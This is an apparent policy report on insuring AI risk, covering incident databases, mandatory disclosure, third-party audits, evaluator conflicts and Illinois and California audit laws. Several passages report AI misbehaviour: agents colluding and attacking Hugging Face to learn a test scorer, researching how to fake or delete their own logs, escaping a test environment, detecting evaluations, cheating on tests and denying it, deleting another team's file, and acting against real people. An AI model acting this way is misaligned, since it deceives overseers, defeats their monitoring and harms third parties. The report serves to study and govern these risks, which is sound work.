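US car insurers created the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. The institute crash-tests cars and publishes ratings, and it lobbied for compulsory airbags. Carmakers redesign their cars to score well, which lets regulators raise the legal minimum, and the institute then makes its tests harder. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in 2010–2016 models than in 1995–1999 models, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to design changes that the ratings prompted. They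 also credit the institute with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century, but this is much weaker evidence of its effect because it didn't exist for most of the century.

The institute can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without the carmaker's permission. AI evaluators cannot test an unreleased frontier model this way because it is not for sale.

The Closed Claims Project is the closest precedent for sharing accident data. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists and malpractice insurers began collecting confidential files on closed claims. Reviewers looked for common causes, and the society used the findings to recommend safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for anaesthetists who adopted them. Trout and colleagues report that anaesthesia deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000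 in the 1990s, while the share of claims for death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

The project probably didn't cause the whole tenfold fall, since better monitoring equipment arrived in the same period. But it gave doctors evidence that monitoring would have prevented many of the injuries in the files, which helped to make the equipment standard. An AI version would have to work faster, because a malpractice claim can take years to close, and by then a developer may have withdrawn the model that caused the harm.

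### What AI incident databases record

The Closed Claims reviewers could see what had happened, how good the care was and how much the insurer paid. People studying AI accidents mostly have news reports. Sean McGregor started the best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, with backing from the non-profit Partnership on AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that anyone can submit an incident, which editors then review. The database's main rival, AIAAIC, also covers broader controversies such as job losses and misleading marketing. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) counted 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in AIAAIC in September 2024.

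The number of incidents depends heavily on who is counting. A roundup by the AI Incident Database (2026) lists 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, or about 49 a month. A mostly automated tracker run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. One OECD entry concerns an employer accused of using AI to choose whom to lay off. The software classed the harm as real rather than potential, although it also called the discrimination "alleged". *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures, likewise counted harms alleged in lawsuits. Counting allegations is reasonable for studying what people complain about, but an insurer needs to know which complaints succeed.

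Many accidents never reach a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six steps to getting there. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, make a record and report it. The report then has to reach the database and be counted as within its scope. Small differences at each step multiply. If one kind of accident has a 90% chance of passing each step, 53% of such accidents end up in the database. If another kind has a 50% chance at each step, fewer than 2% do, so the first kind looks 34 times as common even if both happen equally often.

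The accidents most likely to be reported are dramatic, obviously caused by AI, and suffered by English-speaking consumers who complain loudly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that public databases probably undercount harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The payments case could easily go unreported too. The wholesaler would notice the missing $2 million, but it might record the loss as a bookkeeping error and would have no reason to tell a journalist.

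For an insurer, the worst gap in the data is the cost of each accident. *Whose Risks Count?* has no data on the cost of the incidents it covers. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorts the responses to AI incidents, including legal and financial consequences, but it can include only those that somebody reported. An insurer could use these databases to learn what kinds of things go wrong, but not whether a typical accident costs $5,000 or $5 million.

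The databases also don't record how much people use AI, which an insurer needs to turn a count of accidents into a rate. Trout and colleagues tried to estimate the rate using an index of incidents and an index of usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions. They are right to be cautious, because the fall could also mean that journalists had stopped reporting routine failures.

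### What insurers and courts know

Insurers often don't know which of the claims they have paid involved AI. Allianz, a large insurer, ranks AI as businesses' second-biggest worry, yet AI isn't among the top 20 causes in its claims data. Allianz's explanation is that insurers file most AI losses under headings such as cyber or product liability, and few are set up to track AI separately (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right, but nobody can measure the total until insurers label the claims that involve AI.

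Court records at least involve identifiable claims. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reported on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers rarely appeared. The study may be *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND published two weeks before Sellers's article. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, says they used incident databases and federal lawsuit records. Deployers may rarely appear because they have had few serious accidents so far, or because they are absorbing their losses and settling disputes privately.

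Trout and colleagues cite a much higher number, about 800 consumer suits in 2025 alone, so definitions of an AI lawsuit evidently differ. But the number is clearly rising fast. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026).

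An insurer also cannot use court opinions in place of accident data, because they omit accidents whose victims never sued. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares incident records with US federal court opinions about AI. Discrimination and unequal performance make up 14.88% of incidents, while similar topics make up 4.69% of opinions. Another 26.42% of incidents involve the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart among the opinions.

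### Getting companies to report

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database that combines public reports with their own claims data. Each entry would include the model involved, the type of harm, the estimated loss, the cause and any forensic records. If insurers and their customers filled it in honestly, this would fix most of the problems above.

Insurers have been reluctant to share such data because they hope to price a new risk better than their rivals. In cyber insurance, major insurers didn't form a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, until 2021. Trout and colleagues argue that withholding data makes less sense for AI, since the data goes out of date within months. They add that hallucination rates are less sensitive than records of cyberattacks, because the rates don't help attackers or expose personal information. The second argument is convincing, but the first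 could also support withholding data, because an insurer might want to exploit its data before it goes out of date, and shared data would age just as fast.

Developers have even more to lose from disclosure than insurers do. As the last section described, the threat of lawsuits could lead them to hide near misses, and Trout and colleagues note that insurers have sometimes helped customers bury damaging information. One response is to protect the people who report. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal AI incident database at NIST, modelled on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and other aviation workers send that system confidential reports of unsafe situations, including their own mistakes. NASA runs it and removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator normally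 waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

CSIS expects its database to supply the missing figures on how often AI losses happen and how large they are. The aviation system is an odd model for this because its reports are voluntary, so they don't show how common a problem is, and it mainly collects near misses, which cause no losses to measure. A similar system for AI would still be valuable because it would let a developer's staff warn other developers of dangers without exposing themselves to punishment. For example, they could report that a model had escaped its test environment without doing damage, as reportedly happened at OpenAI in May. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has run a confidential site for reports of attacks on AI systems since April 2025.

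Trout and colleagues think governments will have to make disclosure of serious accidents compulsory. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but mostly only the authorities will see the reports. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state and exempts the reports from public-records requests. Insurers can't use confidential reports to set premiums, so regulators would at least need to publish totals, causes and approximate losses.

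Compulsory reports could also be used as evidence against the company that files them, which gives it a reason to say as little as possible. Keeping the reports out of court altogether would hurt victims, who often have no other way to learn what happened. US aviation law has a sensible compromise, which lets people suing over a crash use the facts that National Transportation Safety Board investigators gathered, but not the Board's conclusions about the cause.

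### Shared research and the Frontier Model Forum

Standards and databases cannot replace research on some AI risks. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most 50 people worldwide work full-time on failures that arise when many AI agents interact. They also say that nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same few providers. They want insurers to fund this work, as car insurers fund crash tests. They also suggest developing "circuit breakers" that would slow or isolate groups of agents when something goes wrong, much as stock exchanges halt trading. These might limit the damage in the shared-model case even if every deployer's own safeguards failed.

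Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body for developers, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance on safety practices and supports research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. It was not set up to certify models, keep a public record of accidents or compensate victims. US nuclear operators went further after the Three Mile Island accident by forming an institute that inspects its members' plants and pools their incident reports. The industry's mutual insurer charges lower premiums for good inspection results.

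Competition law limits only some of this cooperation. In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act lets insurers pool claims data, and Trout and colleagues blame rivalry rather than the law for insurers' failure to do so. But the Act's antitrust exemption doesn't cover boycotts, so insurers could break the law if they jointly refused to cover any company without an AIUC-1 certificate. Trout and colleagues think reinsurers, industry associations or regulators should instead promote minimum requirements that each insurer can choose whether to adopt.

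AI developers have no such exemption. Telling each other about a security flaw is unlikely to cause legal trouble, but agreeing to delay new models until they meet a common standard could look like a plan to restrict competition. Developers could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object, or ask a legislature to require every developer to meet the standard.

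## Having AI systems tested by independent evaluators

A standard is of little use to an insurer or an injured person unless someone checks that the company meets it. The company can check this itself, but it has reason to be lenient if it wants to release a model or buy cheaper insurance. An outside evaluator can do the checking instead.

### Four kinds of evaluation

| Kind | What the evaluator does | What an insurer can learn | What a court can learn |
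|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Gives many models the same set of questions or tasks | Which models tend to do better | Whether a deployer chose a model with a known weakness |
| Performance evaluation | Tries one system on realistic examples of its job | Roughly how often it goes wrong in that job | Whether the company could have found the fault before release |
| Adversarial test | Tries to make the system misbehave | How much effort an attacker needs | Whether the company knew of a weakness and left it |
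| Audit of the organisation | Reads records, interviews staff and checks whether the company follows its own rules | Whether good results are likely to last | Who knew what, and whether anyone ignored a warning |

A performance evaluation that asked Air Canada's chatbot about the airline's own policies might well have caught its error about bereavement fares, which a benchmark score for the underlying model would not have revealed. In the payments case, where a wholesaler's AI agent sends $2 million to the wrong people, an evaluator could test the agent on a few thousand invoices before the wholesaler relied on it. Some would be duplicates or come from suppliers with similar names, and the evaluator would count the wrong payments.

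Adversarial tests matter most where someone will attack the system on purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one security company's tests, includes a competition from November 2026 in which people tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant. An attacker can keep trying, and if attempts were independent, they would have about an even chance of breaking the least resistant model within six attempts and the most resistant within about 230.

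If evaluators quickly break through a system's defences, they have shown that the defences are weak, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the defences are strong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even evaluators who simulate a hostile state's hackers well may fail where the real hackers would succeed.

### Choosing what to examine

An evaluation starts with an agreement on its scope, and the company usually has a large say in what that scope is. After the July breach, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages and files on a message board. About 700 of them joined the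 attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problem. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but weak evidence of whether OpenAI was careless, which depends heavily on what staff saw in late May and how they responded. METR is open about these limits, so an insurer or a judge can allow for them.

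An accurate test can still mislead people if its scope is too narrow. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A company might submit its safest product for testing while its staff use a more dangerous model internally. It might add a tool or loosen a filter after the test. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company may also defend its public product well but keep the model on poorly defended machines, where a thief could copy it.

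Brundage works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes the auditing of frontier AI. He and his co-authors conclude that auditors should examine the whole company. This would matter in the containment case, where a frontier model escapes from a developer's test environment and does $100 billion of damage, because an evaluator that looked only at products on sale would never have seen that model.

### Access and levels of assurance

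With black-box access, an evaluator can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the system works, such as the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's internal activity and its weights, the numbers set during training. Outside-the-box access covers related material, including training data, source code, internal documents and versions of the model without safeguards.

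Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by access, time and methods, so that readers of an audit know how far to rely on it. Their cost estimates are rough, and the dates in the last column are forecasts made in January 2026.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several versions, some written reasoning, a few internal documents | Gaps between paperwork and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
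| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, safety documents, samples of logs, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
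| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

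The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 looks especially valuable for an insurer. An AAL-2 auditor at OpenAI in June could have asked for records of past incidents and learned that models had escaped a test environment in May, whereas an AAL-1 auditor would have had to take the company's word for most of what happened inside it. Even AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively lying, and audits in other industries have a poor record of detecting fraud.

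An insurer considering a policy worth hundreds of millions can afford a $1 million audit, but the same audit would cost far more than a small deployer's entire premium. A start-up that uses someone else's model will have to rely on benchmarks, a short performance evaluation and whatever the developer's auditor has published.

The forecasts may prove optimistic. They depend on investment, and many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that conduct or promote evaluations. In January, they reported that most evaluators still had the same access as ordinary customers, and that those with early access rarely got more than a few weeks. Access has been improving. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators.

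### Testing, reporting and retesting

A careful evaluator writes down what it will measure and what would count as a failure before it runs any tests, so that nobody can pick the most flattering measure afterwards. It keeps its questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them. It also has to confirm that the version it tests is the one customers use, which can be difficult. Brundage and colleagues describe AI providers that switched to a weaker model without notice when their servers were overloaded, or updated a model halfway through an evaluation.

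The evaluator's report should give the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasons for them and any recommended fixes. The company should be able to correct factual errors, and its objections should be recorded so that readers can see how the evaluator dealt with them. METR states in its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

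Brundage and colleagues propose giving the evaluator's full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders get a summary. An insurer would presumably get only the summary, which may leave out weaknesses that lead to claims, so it should ask for the full report before agreeing to cover the company.

Results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining things that change slowly, such as a company's management, once or twice a year, and reviewing big changes, such as a new model, when they happen. Software would check for small changes all the time. If something important changed, the company's certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone had reviewed the change. Nobody has yet agreed how big a change would have to be to trigger this.

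In the shared-model case, where a defect in one model harms the customers of 5,000 deployers in the same week, the defect might arrive in an update from the developer. Every deployer's evaluation would then be out of date at once, even though no deployer had changed anything. The deployers' insurers would need the developer to warn them about such updates, but most insurers would have no contract with the developer.

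### What tests miss

Testing finds common faults much more easily than it rules out rare ones. Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 payments. An evaluator that ran 1,000 trial payments would have a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake.

A more serious problem is that models increasingly suspect when someone is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. This doesn't prove that the suspicion improved its behaviour, but an evaluator can no longer assume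 that the model would behave the same way in ordinary use.

A product that behaves differently during tests can badly mislead a regulator. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving. The equivalent for AI would be to compare test results with records of what a system does for real customers. An insurer could ask for such records, although customers' privacy would limit what it could see.

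Records of what an AI agent did may be unreliable. METR found that agents in the July breach had researched how to fake, edit or delete the transcripts of their own actions, and had successfully prototyped some of the methods. Companies should keep their logs where the agents can't reach them, or an insurer may be unable to establish what caused a loss. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how audits before release and investigations after an accident may get harder.

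Models also cheat on tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI gave five frontier models a set of hacking tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. An evaluator that recorded only the scores would have overestimated the models' skill and missed their dishonesty.

Cheating rates differ widely between models. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. The cheating rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released six days before Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

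These rates won't be exactly the same in real work, but differences this large should interest an insurer. The gap between Neon and Hydrogen also shows that an insurer can't judge a model by who developed it.

For the containment case, evaluators don't agree on what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that the science doesn't yet support talk of "auditing" this risk. Cotra works for METR, an evaluator, but was writing in a personal capacity. Evaluators have little to gain from admitting this problem. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from CDT, a Washington advocacy group, says more broadly that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the evaluator intends.

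### Who picks and pays the evaluator

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A bank that disliked one agency's likely rating could go to another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) found that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007, and later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. This was partly due to conflicts of interest and partly because the agencies had poor models of what would happen if house prices fell across the country. But an agency that corrected its models first would have lost business to its rivals.

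Weil expects the same thing to happen if developers can choose which verification body certifies them. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products, and this works reasonably well, but Weil points out that the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want a strict test. A developer's customers have much less reason to care whether its model might break into a stranger's computers.

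Evaluators can refuse fees and still depend on developers in other ways. METR took no payment for its investigation of the July breach, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Transluce, another non-profit, had done no paid evaluations when it last updated its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, which discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. Such disclosures don't remove the conflict of interest, but they help an insurer decide how much weight to give a favourable report.

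In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many evaluators are closely tied to the AI industry through their donors and staff. Several of these evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that requires a policy on conflicts of interest. In a follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at a developer and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. The last objection seems the most important, because an evaluator that loses access to frontier models can't do its job, whoever funds it. Stricter rules on past employment would help, but they would also shrink a profession that Brundage and colleagues put at only a few hundred people.

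Developers can also control which of their staff talk to evaluators, and about what. Companies need rules about confidential information, but evaluators need to hear from staff who disagree with management. An agreement made before the evaluation could prevent disputes by naming the staff the evaluator may question in private, listing the few subjects that are off limits, and protecting staff who answer honestly.

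### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

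About half of the plants stayed under the old system. At the rest, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool, and engineers repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the false readings came from bad incentives rather than a lack of skill.

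The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. It also involved a quantity that a second engineer could measure again. A second AI evaluator could likewise remeasure a model's error rate on test invoices, but couldn't use a repeat measurement to check a judgement about whether the model might escape from a test environment.

### Applying the remedies to AI

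Assigning evaluators at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. But few evaluators exist, and many specialise. Apollo Research, for example, focuses on deception by AI systems, and SecureBio on biological risks. A random draw would have to happen within each specialism, sometimes between only two or three candidates. It would also give evaluators less reason to improve, unless poor work led to their removal from the list.

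Payment from a pool is easier to arrange, and it would be cheap for the industry. Twenty audits a year at $1 million each would cost $20 million. Developers raise tens of billions for computing power, and $20 million is 0.1% of $20 billion. Developers shouldn't control the pool, because whoever runs it would choose the evaluators. Evaluators would still fear losing access to developers' systems unless the law or an insurance contract guaranteed it whatever they found.

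Back-checks, in which a second team repeats part of the first team's work, would suit benchmarks and performance evaluations because a developer can preserve an exact copy of the model the first team tested, whereas pollution from a chimney varies from day to day. If the two teams got very different results, someone would have to find out why. For harder judgements, a second team could at least check whether the first had read the documents and asked obvious questions. Brundage and colleagues want a body that audits the auditors in this way, modelled on the US board that inspects the auditors of listed companies.

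Weil's preferred remedy is for insurers to hire the evaluators. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a developer's risk and loses the customer if it overestimates that risk, so it wants an accurate evaluation. It could use the same specialists that a verification body would, and it would have a reason to keep checking after selling the policy because its money would still be at risk.

This works well for ordinary losses but less well for catastrophes, because an insurer loses nothing more once the damage passes its policy limit. Beyond that point, it has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Suppose the containment case has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, and the developer has a $1 billion policy. The expected damage is $100 million a year, of which the insurer would bear $1 million. An audit that led the developer to halve the risk would be worth $50 million to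 society but only $500,000 to the insurer, so the insurer wouldn't pay $1 million for the audit on these grounds alone.

Weil accepts this point and would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Disclosure would save insurers from each paying to find the same fault in the same model. Weil also argues that precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as stronger containment during tests, mostly reduce catastrophic risks too. In the example, the audit would pay for itself if it also saved the insurer more than $500,000 a year in smaller claims. Weil's argument is plausible for containment but less convincing for dangers that cause no small accidents first.

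### When the evaluator is careless

Making evaluators pay for careless work would put some of their money at stake. Under the rule in *Ultramares*, however, an insurer that lost money by relying on a developer's audit might recover nothing, because it had no special relationship with the auditor. Weil's proposal would help because an insurer that hired the evaluator itself could sue for breach of contract.

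People who suffer physical harm have a better chance of holding an evaluator liable. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the magazine whose seal of approval they carried. A closer parallel comes from Europe, where the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier it had hired, was auditing its quality controls. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier in this position has no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the product, but must act on evidence that something may be wrong. In 2021, a Paris appeals court held TÜV Rheinland liable to victims.

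Unlimited liability would probably drive good evaluators away from the most dangerous systems. In the containment case, an evaluator worth $20 million would owe $1 billion if it had to pay even 1% of the damage. Brundage and colleagues worry that evaluators will refuse such work. They want to protect evaluators who act in good faith from lawsuits by developers that dislike the results, but they warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for the harm. One compromise would be to cap an evaluator's liability for carelessness at perhaps ten times its fee, require it to carry insurance for that amount, and leave the developer liable for the rest. The cap shouldn't apply to an evaluator that knowingly signs a false report.

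### When the test itself causes harm

Tests of dangerous abilities can injure people who aren't involved in the tests. OpenAI was running a test when its models broke into Hugging Face, and outside evaluators have had accidents too. In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents internet access during a hacking test so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the agents ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models. AISI reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

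AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work.

If the agents had done serious damage, the victims could have sued the British government, which is liable for its employees' negligence much as a private employer is. They would have had to prove that giving the agents internet access without closer monitoring was careless. They might also have sued the developers, but the developers would have replied that they didn't run the test. The government could have paid if it lost, whereas a private evaluator with $1 million in fees and few assets would be judgment-proof, unable to pay its victims what it owed them.

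Channelling liability to the developer would give victims someone who could pay, but it would also give the evaluator less reason to contain its tests. For private evaluators, it would be better to agree with the developer on who would pay for an accident before a dangerous test begins. The developer could add the evaluator to its liability policy, with the evaluator paying the first part of any loss. An insurer that requires such tests before covering a developer should make sure that someone's policy covers the tests too.

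## Licensing verification bodies and deciding what a certificate counts for in court

In most places, anyone can set up as an AI evaluator and issue certificates. An insurer can learn from experience which evaluators do good work, but a judge hearing one lawsuit or a company choosing a chatbot usually can't. A government can help them by licensing the evaluators it trusts as verification bodies. It then has to decide how much a certificate from these bodies should help a company in court.

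### Regulatory markets and private governance

The idea goes back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield. They proposed that governments set the results AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Every company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, but their customers would still have to achieve the required results.

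Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that earned a certificate would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, a non-profit that takes no donations from companies, turned the proposal into model legislation.

Supporters of both versions argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. The process has four steps:

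1. The state sets an outcome. For AI agents that pay invoices, this might be no more than one wrong payment in 10,000.
2. It licenses verification bodies that have a credible way of checking whether companies achieve the outcome.
3. The bodies test companies and certify those that pass.
4. The state watches how certified companies perform and revokes the licence of any body that has been too lenient.

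This could work well for the payments case, where a wholesaler's AI agent sends $2 million to the wrong people. Wrong payments are easy to count, so the state would soon see which body's customers made too many. It would work much less well for the containment case, where a frontier model escapes from a test and does $100 billion of damage, because the state can't wait for several escapes to find out which body was too lenient.

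Weil objects mainly to the fourth step, because the state needs experts who can check a body's technical judgements to catch a lenient one, and the lack of such experts was the reason for using private bodies. This objection is slightly overstated, because a regulator can repeat a small sample of the bodies' tests with far fewer staff than it would need to test every company. But it still needs some staff who can run the tests and stand up to powerful companies that dislike the results.

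Revoking a licence is also hard when there are few verification bodies. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a comparison of new laws by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, shows how much an auditor has to lose by citing Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's false accounts. But its collapse left only four big accounting firms. When KPMG, one of the four, admitted in 2005 that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters, US prosecutors settled with it instead of taking it to trial. A state with five verification bodies might be just as reluctant to close one, since all its customers would suddenly need new certificates.

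### Illinois: compulsory audits without licences

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028.

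Illinois does not license the auditors. Each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, which must have demonstrated competence. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These conditions rule out the crudest conflicts of interest, but the auditor still has a reason to please the developer, because it hopes to be hired again next year. That incentive was probably a major cause of biased reporting by pollution auditors in Gujarat.

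The developer writes and publishes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state doesn't set a safety outcome the developer must meet. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The auditor checks whether the framework covers the required subjects and whether the developer has followed it. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so it has some reason to promise little. Publication limits this a bit, because insurers and rivals can compare frameworks.

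Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. An insurer considering a policy would therefore get more information than most evaluators publish now.

The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A first fine for skipping the audit might be no more than the price of the audit, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $3 million in less than three hours. The fines and the embarrassment of openly ignoring the law are probably enough to make developers hire an auditor. But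 the fines give a developer little reason to keep an expensive promise in its framework if it thinks the auditor won't notice a violation.

The payments case falls far outside the act, but the containment case is covered because the framework has to address risks from models that a developer uses internally, including models that get around the developer's controls. The act gives victims no new right to sue, but it doesn't affect their existing claims, and they could use the published report as evidence.

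### California: licences without compulsory audits

California passed two laws that set up a system for AI auditors but don't require AI companies to use them. The governor signed both on 9 September (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

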